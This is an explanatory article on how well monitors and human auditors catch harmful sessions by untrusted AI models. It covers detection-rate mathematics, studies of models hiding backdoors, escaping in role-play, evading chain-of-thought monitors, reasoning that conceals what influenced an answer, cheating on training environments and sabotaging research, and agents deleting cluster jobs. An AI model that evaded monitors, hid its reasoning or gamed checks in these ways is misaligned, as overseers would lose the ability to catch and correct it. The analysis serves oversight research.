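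Whether a reset is enough depends on which curve moved. A reset worked reasonably well in a breast cancer screening study by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran Google's mammography software at two British screening services without letting it influence care, using thresholds set on images from around 2016. On new images from late 2023 onwards, the software would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further checks, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the thresholds based on recall rates, because they did not yet know which women had cancer. The software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Only once the researchers knew the outcomes could they check that the software still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as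 well as before. The area under the ROC curve was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, though they had just 73 cancers for this check.

The opposite happened with software that detects AI-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 AI models rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on a vendor's earlier models caught 99% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 4, but a detector updated in the same way caught only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study. In the two-curve model, separation fell from about 4.7 to 0.6. The human-written abstracts had not changed, so a journal that tracked only false alarms would have missed the drop in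 detection.

But greater strength does not explain this collapse. For 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors in the study, detectors trained on those predecessors still caught at least 85% of rewrites. The two exceptions were the models whose vocabulary differed most from that of earlier ones. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested a commercial detector, which wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but only 6.5% of GPT-5's, and its misses had no clear relation to a model's release date. A new model can therefore be easier to detect than an old one. The separation has to be measured again after a change of model because it cannot be inferred from a capability score alone.

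*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) covers the general statistical problem in which the distributions of harmless and harmful cases both change. Earlier theory assumed that only the harmful cases change, so a threshold that kept false positives within a limit on old data also did so on new data. If the harmless cases change too, the same threshold may produce more false positives than the limit allows, and a small sample of new harmless cases is not enough to rule this out.

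### How much depends on the shape of the curves

All these percentages come from two normal curves of equal width, and real scores may have another shape.

A common alternative is the logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal bell but has thicker tails. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, use it to describe how animals decide between two similar stimuli. They note that the two kinds of curve can be hard to tell apart in experiments. In the logistic version, a simple rule links the detection rate *D* to the false-positive rate *f*:

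ln(*D*/(1 − *D*)) = ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) + d′

The odds of flagging a harmful session are a fixed multiple of the odds of flagging a harmless one. At the company's starting point, the odds are 3 to 1 for harmful sessions (75%) and 1 to 99 for harmless ones (1%), so the multiple is 297 and d′ is its natural logarithm, 5.69. This is larger than 3 only because the logistic formula measures distance in different units.

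Cutting this separation by a third, as when the normal separation falls from 3 to 2, reduces the multiple to about 44.5. At a 1% budget, the odds for a harmful session are then 44.5 to 99, a detection rate of 31%. Restoring 75% would take a budget of 6.3%. The normal curves gave 37% and 9.2%, so the logistic curves make the loss somewhat larger and the budget increase needed to restore detection somewhat smaller. Extra volume also reduces detection more with the logistic curves. With three times as many sessions and no loss of separation, detection falls to 50% instead of 61%, because the logistic curve has a thicker tail and the threshold has to rise further to exclude the same number of harmless sessions. The company should therefore not rely on any of these detection rates to within a few percentage points. But with either set of curves, losing a third of the separation more than halves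 detection and multiplies the audits needed to restore it by at least six.

The bell curve for harmful sessions may also be wider than the one for harmless sessions. *Imagery*, a paper on perception and mental images, explains that if a signal varies from case to case, its variation adds to that of the noise. Harmful sessions probably vary in this way too, since some harm is blatant and some is subtle. In perception experiments, scores for cases with a signal often vary more than scores for cases without one. The median result in one experiment in *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* implies a spread about 1.16 times as large.

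Lages (2024), in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, gives formulas for this case. Let σ be the spread of harmful scores divided by that of harmless scores, and measure the separation in standard deviations of the harmless scores. Then:

detection rate = Φ((d′ − *t*)/σ)

Suppose σ is 1.5. At a 1% budget, detection is 67% with a separation of 3, 41% with a separation of 2 and 19% with a separation of 1. Detection falls more slowly than with equal spread because a wide harmful bell leaves some sessions above the threshold even when the average is well below it. But the same bell also has a long left tail of inconspicuous sessions, so a high detection rate requires a large budget. Reaching 75% would take a budget of 16% with a separation of 2 and about 50% with a separation of 1.

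A narrow harmful bell has the opposite effect. If σ is 0.5, perhaps because the new model does harm in much the same way each time, detection falls from 91% at a separation of 3 to 26% at 2 and less than 1% at 1. A threshold that worked well on the old model could then miss most harm after a modest loss of separation.

The company cannot tell which of these cases applies from one detection rate and one false-positive rate. Lages points out that two rates are too few to determine separation, threshold and spread together. The company therefore needs to keep the score of each planted test, not just the number of tests that reached the threshold.

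### Several attempts

A detection rate of 37% applies to one harmful session. If the untrusted model acts harmfully more than once, the company has several chances to notice. When attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the odds of another, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts reaches an auditor is:

1 − (1 − *D*)^*n*

A monitor with a 37% detection rate has a 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%, chance of missing three attempts in a row. It is therefore as likely to flag at least one of the three as a monitor with a 75% detection rate is to flag a single attempt. At a detection rate of 9%, it would take about 14 attempts to reach the same chance.

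This is some comfort if each harmful session does limited damage and the company would withdraw the model after finding one. But the harmful sessions before the first flag have already happened, and on average there are (1 − *D*)/*D* of them. That is a third of a session at a detection rate of 75%, 1.7 sessions at 37%, and almost ten at 9%. If a single session can do serious damage, later chances to detect the model help little.

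Treating the attempts as independent is also optimistic. The same monitor reads every attempt with the same instructions, and a model may attempt harm in similar ways each time, so whatever made the first attempt hard to recognise may make the next one hard to recognise too.

Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to make it more reliable. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 finding that such versions do not fail independently. The accompanying theory is that some inputs are hard for every team, however separately they work. The paper adds a more extreme case from a satellite catalogue, in which two data checks used the same file of constants and so could not disagree about a status code even when it was wrong.

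AI-written programs show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 programs by AI coding agents on a million test cases. Independent failures would have coincided on about 115 cases, but the actual count was 429. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) combined programs in groups of three and obtained only 43% of the reliability gain expected if failures were independent. That share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs in a group. These experiments measured errors in programs, not a monitor's misses, so the percentages do not carry over to the company. The single-model groups are the closer comparison because the company has one monitor reading the work of one model.

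Suppose that the monitor flags 70% of harmful sessions in half of the company's projects, where it understands the work well, and 4% in the other half, where it understands the work poorly. The average is still 37%. If all of the model's attempts fall within one project, the chance that at least one of three reaches an auditor is 54%, compared with 75% if the attempts were flagged independently. With ten attempts, it is 67% instead of 99%. The company would keep missing nearly all the harm in projects that the monitor understands poorly, and it would not learn this from planted tests if it looked only at the overall average.

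## What experiments show about weak overseers and stronger models

The last section assumed that the separation falls from 3 to 2, which cuts the invented company's detection rate from 75% to 37%. To test whether a stronger untrusted model causes such a fall, researchers have to change the strength of one model while keeping the other the same. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 language models play four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. The models played both roles, so the researchers could measure separately how much extra strength helps the overseer and how much it helps the model it oversees.

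### A rating for each role

Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the rating system of competitive chess. In each game a model has one rating as overseer, *G*, and another as the overseen model, *H*. The ratings predict who wins:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer's rating is 200 points lower, its chance of winning is 24%. If it is 400 points lower, the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%.

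These role ratings describe skill at one game only. As a measure of general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then modelled how a role rating depends on the general rating *g*:

- up to a general rating of *g*₁, the role rating stays at a low level *R*₁
- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, it is *R*₁ + α × (*g* − *g*₁)
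- from *g*₂ upwards, it stays at a high level *R*₂

The lower plateau represents players too weak for the game, and the upper one represents players with nothing left to learn, such as experts at tic-tac-toe. Between the plateaus, the slope α is the number of role points gained per general point. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy produced the expected pattern of flat, rising and flat again, with some deviations among the weaker models.

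### Results of the four games

In Debate, the overseer judges which of two arguing models is right. Mafia is a party game in which five players try to identify a hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and the overseer inspects the code. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company and a third model decides whether it succeeds.

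| Game | Overseen model's rating as its general capability rises | Overseer's rating as its general capability rises | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | nearly flat | rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rises | rises more steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | rises steeply | nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | nearly flat | rises | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column assume that developers bridge the gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every stage has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate for the best number of stages in each game. A company with one monitor has only a single stage, so by the same calculation its success rate can't be higher than the figure in the table and may be lower. For example, suppose a game favours the overseer by 400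 points when both players are equally capable, and one general point adds one role point in both roles. A single stage across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time.

The estimates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, since the tested models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. In Debate, 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

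### When the monitor stays the same

If a company changes only its untrusted model, *G* stays constant, and the effect on oversight depends on the slope for the overseen model. Suppose the monitor wins 75% of games against the old model, and the new model's general rating is 200 points higher. With a slope of zero, the monitor still wins 75%. With a slope of 1 it wins 49%, and with a slope of 2 it wins 23%. These slopes are invented to show that the same gain in general capability can have no effect or a very large one.

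The slope for the overseen model was close to zero in Debate and Wargames. Wargames still has the lowest success rate in the table. According to the fitted ratings, a weak overseer does badly there against almost any opponent, so a stronger opponent makes little difference. Debate results also varied across the four question sets, and on one of them extra capability helped neither the judge nor the debaters much.

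Backdoor Code comes closest to the company's situation, because the overseer inspects finished work for deliberate harm. To succeed, the overseen model had to write a backdoor that worked and that the overseer missed. Its slope was steep because stronger models produced many more working backdoors, but Engels and colleagues found that these were no more likely to escape notice than the working backdoors of weaker models.

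This can raise a model's rating without any loss of detection. In an invented example, the old model produces a working backdoor in 20% of its attempts and the new one in 60%, and the monitor flags 75% of working backdoors from either. The old model then succeeds in 5% of games and the new one in 15%, so the new model's rating is about 210 points higher. If the company's harmful sessions also tripled, from 10 a week to 30, the number missed would rise from 2.5 to 7.5 a week, even with the detection rate still at 75%.

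So a stronger model can be more dangerous without being harder to detect. The evidence for this is limited. Stronger models put working backdoors into more programs, possibly including harder ones, so the comparison with weaker models may not cover the same programs. The models also acted on instructions, and Engels and colleagues describe many of the backdoors as obvious to humans. Models much stronger than any available in early 2025 may hide harm better. The game also has no penalty for false alarms. An overseer that called every program malicious would win every time, so its win rate doesn't measure how many harmless sessions it would send to auditors.

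### Checking other models' mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the strength of both the checker and the model being checked, using models that made honest errors. Fifteen models solved problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and a model's strength was the share of problems it could solve. Each model also checked solutions by all 15 and judged each one correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer. Rejecting a wrong solution corresponds to a detection, and rejecting a correct one to a false positive.

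Stronger models' errors were much harder to find. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all checkers. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions were well organised.

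This is the clearest evidence here that a fixed overseer misses more as the other model improves. But the fall in detection from 68% to 17% does not measure lost separation, because Zhou and colleagues did not hold the false-positive rate constant, and checkers also accepted more correct solutions from stronger models. Suppose the checker wrongly rejected 10% of the weaker model's correct solutions, which would give a separation of 1.75 in the two-curve model. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the stronger model's, the separation would have fallen to 1.10, and detection at a 1% budget would drop from 28% to 11%. If it wrongly rejected only 0.34%, the separation would still be 1.75 and the checker would only have become more lenient, so the company could restore detection by lowering its threshold.

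A checker's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematical problems, where guessing would achieve 50%. The advantage of GPT-4o over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank as the solver became stronger, because both checkers missed more errors. A company may therefore gain least from switching to a moderately stronger monitor when its untrusted model is very strong.

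Checkers also raised more false alarms on harder problems. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution. For 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions to hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own working. If the company gives its new model harder tasks, its monitor may flag more harmless sessions for the same reason.

These results don't directly show how well a monitor finds deliberate harm. A solver overlooks its own honest mistakes, and a checker with similar training may overlook them too. A model that does harm on purpose has not overlooked it, and may or may not be good at hiding it. This difference could explain why stronger models' errors were harder to find in this study, but their working backdoors were no harder to find in Backdoor Code.

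### How readable a model's reasoning is

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Monitors often read this text, called the *chain of thought*, along with the model's finished work, and it can reveal why a model did something. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can infer what a model did, or what influenced it, from the material available. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on September 3, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

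OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this statement. The same monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, oversaw both models. In some tests, the researchers altered the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to tell whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, it had to identify the steps a model had taken to solve a problem, or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. A separate grader supplied the correct answers. The comparison is imperfect as a test of capability because the monitor read its own kind of reasoning in one case and another model's in the other.

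Changing the untrusted model could reduce or increase detection, depending on what the monitor read. The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths when it read the chain of thought, either alone or together with the actions. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions and outputs.

Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, an added opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. The equal-length comparison may overstate how well a company's monitor would perform, because that monitor reads whatever the model actually writes.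 At the medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower in almost all tests.

The better results for actions alone had mixed causes. In two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra hid them less well. In a coding test, the results differed because GPT-5.6 Sol's harmless work looked suspicious and caused false alarms.

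OpenAI summarised these tests with a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses this score and defines it as the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. OpenAI does not report the score at a fixed false-positive rate, and very different monitors can have the same score. A monitor with a 75% detection rate and 1% false positives scores 0.74, as does one with an 86% detection rate and 14% false positives. In the two-curve model, the second monitor would detect only 43% of harmful sessions if the company raised its threshold to stay within a 1% false-positive budget.

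When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company stresses that its concern about evasion rests largely on such tests, and that Astra generally respects security and safety restrictions better. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. The lower count could mean that Astra misbehaves less, but Astra is also harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed more.

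### Whether capability explains the decline

More capable models are plausibly harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. If a model no longer needs to write down an intermediate step, the monitor has less to read.

Other research suggests that this link is not fixed. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same output. Several of the strongest models of 2025 scored highly. These scores cannot be combined with OpenAI's to show a trend, because the two sets measure different things. Emmons and colleagues also did not test models trying to evade a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that made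 models' reasoning more useful for predicting their behaviour on three safety benchmarks. Two equally capable models could therefore differ in monitorability because their developers trained them differently.

A network's design may also affect how well its reasoning can be monitored. Some observers have speculated that Astra passes each step repeatedly through the same layers, which would let it do more computation without writing anything down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) varied the number of passes in two small models built this way. The monitor had to tell whether the reasoning openly relied on information in the input, such as a suggested answer. When the smaller model was told to conceal this reliance, increasing the passes from four to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems.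 The score also fell in science and engineering, but changed little on the other five tasks.

The models' ability to solve the problems stayed about the same on most tasks, so readability can decline without a gain in measured capability. But Wang and colleagues found no general disadvantage for looped models compared with ordinary ones of similar size or depth. Their score does not count false alarms, so it does not give a detection rate at a fixed budget either.

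Another possible explanation is that stronger models have more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI measures this with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that tell a model to write its chain of thought under a constraint, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When its chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats a high score as an early warning that a model might be able to hide its reasoning.

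In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that, across 12 models, those better at adding material to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out were often harder to monitor, though the relation varied between tests. The two abilities tended not to go together, so an average over all instructions can hide the one that matters more for a monitor.

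### Why capability points do not convert into detection rates

None of these studies shows how much separation a company loses for each point its untrusted model gains over the monitor. The Elo formula would give an estimate only if winning a game meant detecting harm at a constant false-positive rate, which none of the four games measures. Under that assumption, a 400-point rise in the overseen model's role rating would divide the overseer's odds of detection by ten, just as it divides the odds of winning. This fits the logistic version of the two-curve model, in which a given loss of separation also divides the odds of detection by a fixed number. The company's detection rate would then fall from 75% to 23%.

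The general capability gap is even less informative. In the model used by Engels and colleagues, two pairs of models with the same gap can have different win rates, because the win rate also depends on the slopes and on how far the game favours one side. The gap alone would determine the win rate only if both slopes were equal. The slopes also varied from game to game, so a slope measured in Wargames would not apply to software development.

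Monitors with nearly the same area under the ROC curve can differ widely in how much they detect at a fixed budget, so averages over thresholds do not help either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a monitor's accuracy is not enough to determine whether it will prevent harm.

Some of the studies described earlier did fix the false-positive rate, but to answer other questions. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors at a false-positive limit of 10%, with a single model writing all the agents' messages. Nakajima and Mizuno kept the rate at 1% while new AI models replaced old ones, but they were detecting AI-written text, not harm.

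Detection depends heavily on how much separation changes as the capability gap grows. If every additional 100 points of gap reduced separation by 0.1, a 400-point increase would lower detection from 75% to 61%. If every 100 points reduced separation by 0.5, the same increase would lower detection to 9%. The experiments reported here cannot rule out either value, or a case in which detection improves.

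To measure the relation, researchers would need harmless and harmful sessions from several untrusted models, scored by several monitors, with a separate threshold for each pair set to give the same false-positive rate. Estimating a 1% rate to within a tenth of its value takes 40,000 harmless sessions for each model. With 15 models in each role, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, researchers would have to run 600,000 harmless sessions and score each one 15 times, which would be expensive. A company that wants to know only how its own monitor handles its own new model would need to measure one pair instead of 225.

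## How much human reviewers can check, and how reliably

If the company measured the separation for its new untrusted model, it would learn only how many harmful sessions reach an auditor. The auditor must still have enough time to examine each session and be able to recognise any harm in it. A stronger model can make both harder, because its sessions may be longer and fewer people may understand its work.

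### An audit budget in hours

At 30 minutes each, the invented company's 1,000 audits take 500 hours a week, which is full-time work for twelve or thirteen people. Suppose the new model's sessions take four times as long to audit. The same staff can then do only 250 audits, so the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 2.81 standard deviations above the harmless average. Detection then falls from 75% to 58% with a separation of 3, and from 37% to 21% with a separation of 2.

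At a given separation, the detection rate depends only on the share of sessions that staff can audit, so quadrupling the length of an audit has the same effect as quadrupling the number of sessions. If audits take four times as long and the new model completes three times as many sessions, the company can audit one session in 1,200 instead of one in 100. The detection rate is then 44% at a separation of 3 and 13% at a separation of 2.

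Managers may prefer to keep doing 1,000 audits and allow 30 minutes for each, instead of the two hours a proper audit now takes. The threshold can then stay where it was, and 75% of harmful sessions still reach an auditor. With a separation of 3, these hurried audits find more harm overall only if auditors recognise harm in the sessions they read at least 77% as often as they would in full audits. With a separation of 2, 56% is enough, because a poor monitor ranks more of the harmful sessions lower, where only a larger number of audits will reach them. To choose between hurried and full audits, the company has to measure how often its auditors recognise harm at each pace.

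### From flagged to recognised

Let *r* be the share of harmful sessions that auditors recognise when they open them. The share of all harmful sessions that the company finds is then:

share found = *D* × *r*

The company should measure *r* on harmful sessions that score above the threshold. These are probably more blatant than other harmful sessions, so a test that includes both could underestimate how well auditors do on the sessions they review.

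The next table changes one thing at a time. It is based on the assumption that auditors recognise 90% of the harm in the old model's sessions. The 60% in the last row is also an assumption.

| Situation | Audits a week | Detection rate | Recognised by auditors | Share of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, separation 3 | 1,000 | 75% | 90% | 67% |
| Audits take four times as long | 250 | 58% | 90% | 52% |
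| Separation also falls to 2 | 250 | 21% | 90% | 19% |
| Recognition also falls to 60% | 250 | 21% | 60% | 13% |

Even 60% may be optimistic for difficult work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, people flagged 55% of the sabotaged assignments. If the company's auditors did equally well on the old model's sessions, they would find 41% of the harm instead of 75%.

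The people in that study also flagged 35% of the harmless assignments. At that rate, the company's auditors would flag about 340 harmless sessions a week along with four harmful ones. Someone would have to examine all of these again, and the 500 hours cover only the first review.

Recognition may fall as the model gets stronger, for several reasons. To judge whether an odd step was sabotage or a sensible choice, an auditor has to know how the task could have been done, and fewer people know this for harder tasks. In a longer session, the harmful step is also a smaller part of what the auditor reads. And if the model writes down less of its reasoning, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, the auditor loses the same evidence as the monitor, so recognition and detection can fall together. How far recognition falls for a given gain in the model's strength is unknown and will depend on the auditors'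 expertise and whether they can run the code or only read it.

### How much Anthropic's researchers read

Anthropic's disclosures show that a person may see little of the flagged material. Anthropic's employees use its models for much of their programming, and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company monitored this work. For more than 90% of employees, Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands written by Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with private user data.

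These checks produced about 10,000 positives a week. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

Twenty out of 10,000 is 0.2%. The researcher may have read a larger share of the flagged transcripts, because one transcript can produce several positives. If each produced ten, the share would be 2%. Reading all 10,000 positives at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours a week, or 125 people working full time.

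The summaries let the researcher review more, but the researcher can recognise harm only if it appears in the summary. Summaries save the most time on long sessions, which also contain the most material that a summary could omit.

By April 2026, Anthropic had two monitors, according to its update on alignment risk. One received only the untrusted model's output, and the other also received the material the model was responding to. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the share of work they covered depended on the type of work. A second stage removed 95% of one monitor's positives and sent about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Across both monitors, researchers reviewed about 50 transcripts a week by hand.

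Anthropic published its next Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August figures in the table come second-hand from the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring model | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 |
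| Share of work the monitors read | at least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | 100%, 25%, 5%, 0.2% or 0.02%, depending on type | the same five rates |
| Transcripts reviewed by people | about 20 a week | about 50 a week | about 50 a week |

We cannot calculate what share of the positives people read in April or August without a weekly total. If the monitors had still produced 10,000 positives a week, 50 transcripts would be 0.5% of them. If a filter had removed 95% of them, 500 would have remained, and people would have read 10% of those.

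The number of flags can also change a lot while the staff stays the same. The monitor that read both sides of the exchange flagged 0.3% of internal traffic when it answered immediately, and 1% after Anthropic switched to a version that reasoned before answering. The two figures come from different periods, so the traffic may also have changed. But a company with one auditor for every flag would have needed more than three times as many auditors after such a switch. At Anthropic, the automated stages between the monitor and the researchers can handle the extra flags.

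Suppose the invented company could audit only 50 of its 100,000 weekly sessions and chose them by suspicion score alone. The threshold would be 3.29 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the company would detect 39% of harmful sessions if the separation were 3, or 10% if it were 2. Anthropic's pipeline could do better, because its filter and summaries use information that a single score leaves out, or worse, because each stage can discard a harmful transcript. In one small test, the filter kept four of five planted transcripts.

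A correct flag does not always reach a human reviewer. On two occasions, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but the pipeline did not bring either to a researcher's attention. Anthropic thinks the likely cause was the pipeline's second stage, which concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. An evaluation that counted only the monitor's flags would have recorded both cases as successes.

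### What the sampling rates mean for a long session

A sampling rate of 25% does not mean that the monitor misses three quarters of all sessions. When it checks one action, it also reads the actions that came before it. A harmful step can therefore come to its attention through any later action in the same session. If the monitor checks each action with probability *s*, independently of the others, and *n* actions follow the harmful one, the chance that it reads the harmful step at least once is:

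1 − (1 − *s*)^(*n* + 1)

If nine later actions follow an action, the chance that at least one of the ten is sampled is 94% at a sampling rate of 25%, 65% at 10%, and 2% at 0.2%. With 99 later actions, the chance at the 0.2% rate is 18%. Anthropic similarly says that its 25% sample covers most of the work in its most common agent software because most transcripts contain many actions.

The formula gives the chance that the monitor reads the step, not the chance that the monitor flags it. Few actions follow a step near the end of a session, so the monitor is less likely to read it. A very long transcript may also exceed what the monitor can process at once.

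The low sampling rates matter because serious incidents can occur in work that is rarely sampled. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the category sampled at 0.2%. The commentary also describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster while no monitor covered it. Staff found out from the deletion itself, and without a monitoring record Anthropic could not confirm its belief that the agent had made a mistake. More auditors would not have helped, because there was no flag to audit.

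### Reviewers who almost never find harm

An auditor who opens a hundred harmless sessions in a row may read the next one less carefully. In February, Anthropic reported a similar problem among its own employees. Claude Code usually asks users to approve any command that isn't on their list of permitted ones, but Anthropic considered this review weak, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and users have learned not to worry. Most users had also set Claude Code to approve code changes and simple commands automatically, although employees still often skimmed or read the results.

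Those users differ from auditors because they want to finish their own work, they see every command instead of the most suspicious ones, and they can approve a command in a second. The invented company's auditors have time set aside for the job, and about one in 130 of the sessions they open is harmful. That is still rare enough to cause concern, because people who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

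*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists at a hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later viewed the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

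If the company's auditors behaved the same way, they would recognise 88% of harmful sessions in a test with many harmful examples but only 70% in everyday work. With a detection rate of 75%, the company would expect to find 66% of the harm but would find 52%. The comparison is imperfect because a radiologist looks at an image for a familiar disease, while an auditor reads a long record and may not know what form the harm will take. But the radiologists were experienced and doing their usual job, and cancer was about as rare in their work as harm is among the company's flagged sessions.

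An experiment with text supports the same conclusion. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, gave each participant 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks succeeded more often when they were rarest. At 1%, each person met only three attacks, too few to show much about any individual's performance. The participants were also doing clerical work instead of investigating suspicious cases.

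A common explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. If so, the auditor also has a threshold, and raises it after a long run of harmless sessions. This is reasonable for any single session, which is very probably harmless, but it means the auditor reports fewer harmful ones.

The effect can be large if auditors find it hard to tell harmful from harmless work. In the two-curve model, the rates in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* correspond to a separation of only about 0.5 between people's judgements of sabotaged and harmless assignments. About half the assignments they reviewed were sabotaged. Suppose months of harmless sessions made them more cautious, so that they flagged only 5% of harmless assignments instead of 35%. Under the same model, they would recognise 13% of the sabotaged ones, and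 the company would find 10% of its harmful sessions.

This problem gets worse as the separation between the monitor's scores shrinks, because fewer harmful sessions reach the auditors. If twelve or thirteen auditors share 1,000 audits a week, each opens a harmful session about every 12 days when the separation is 3, every three to four weeks when it is 2, and about every three months when it is 1. Their workload stays the same, but they have less and less reason to expect harm. A calculation that lowers the detection rate but leaves *r* unchanged will therefore tend to underestimate the loss.

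Security teams call it alert fatigue when people receive so many false alarms that they start to dismiss alerts without investigating them. Hospitals have the same problem with warnings such as sepsis alerts. The prevalence effect depends on how rare harm is among the cases people check, while alert fatigue also depends on how many alerts they get and how often the alerts interrupt other work. The invented company can limit the number of alerts by keeping to its audit budget, but its auditors will still find harm in fewer than 1% of the cases they check.

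### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Reviewers can also make mistakes when problems are common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company checks its training environments, which are the tasks it trains its models on and the software that scores the results. A model may earn a high score by cheating in a flawed environment, and Anthropic's research suggests that this can teach it to cheat elsewhere.

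Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to decide what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were piling up faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments in production for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and put them back into use only after fixing them.

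Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company does not say how often this happened or why. The rarity of real problems is a less likely explanation here than it was for command approvals, since at least one environment in ten had a problem. Other possible causes are too little time per flag, unclear rules and difficult cases.

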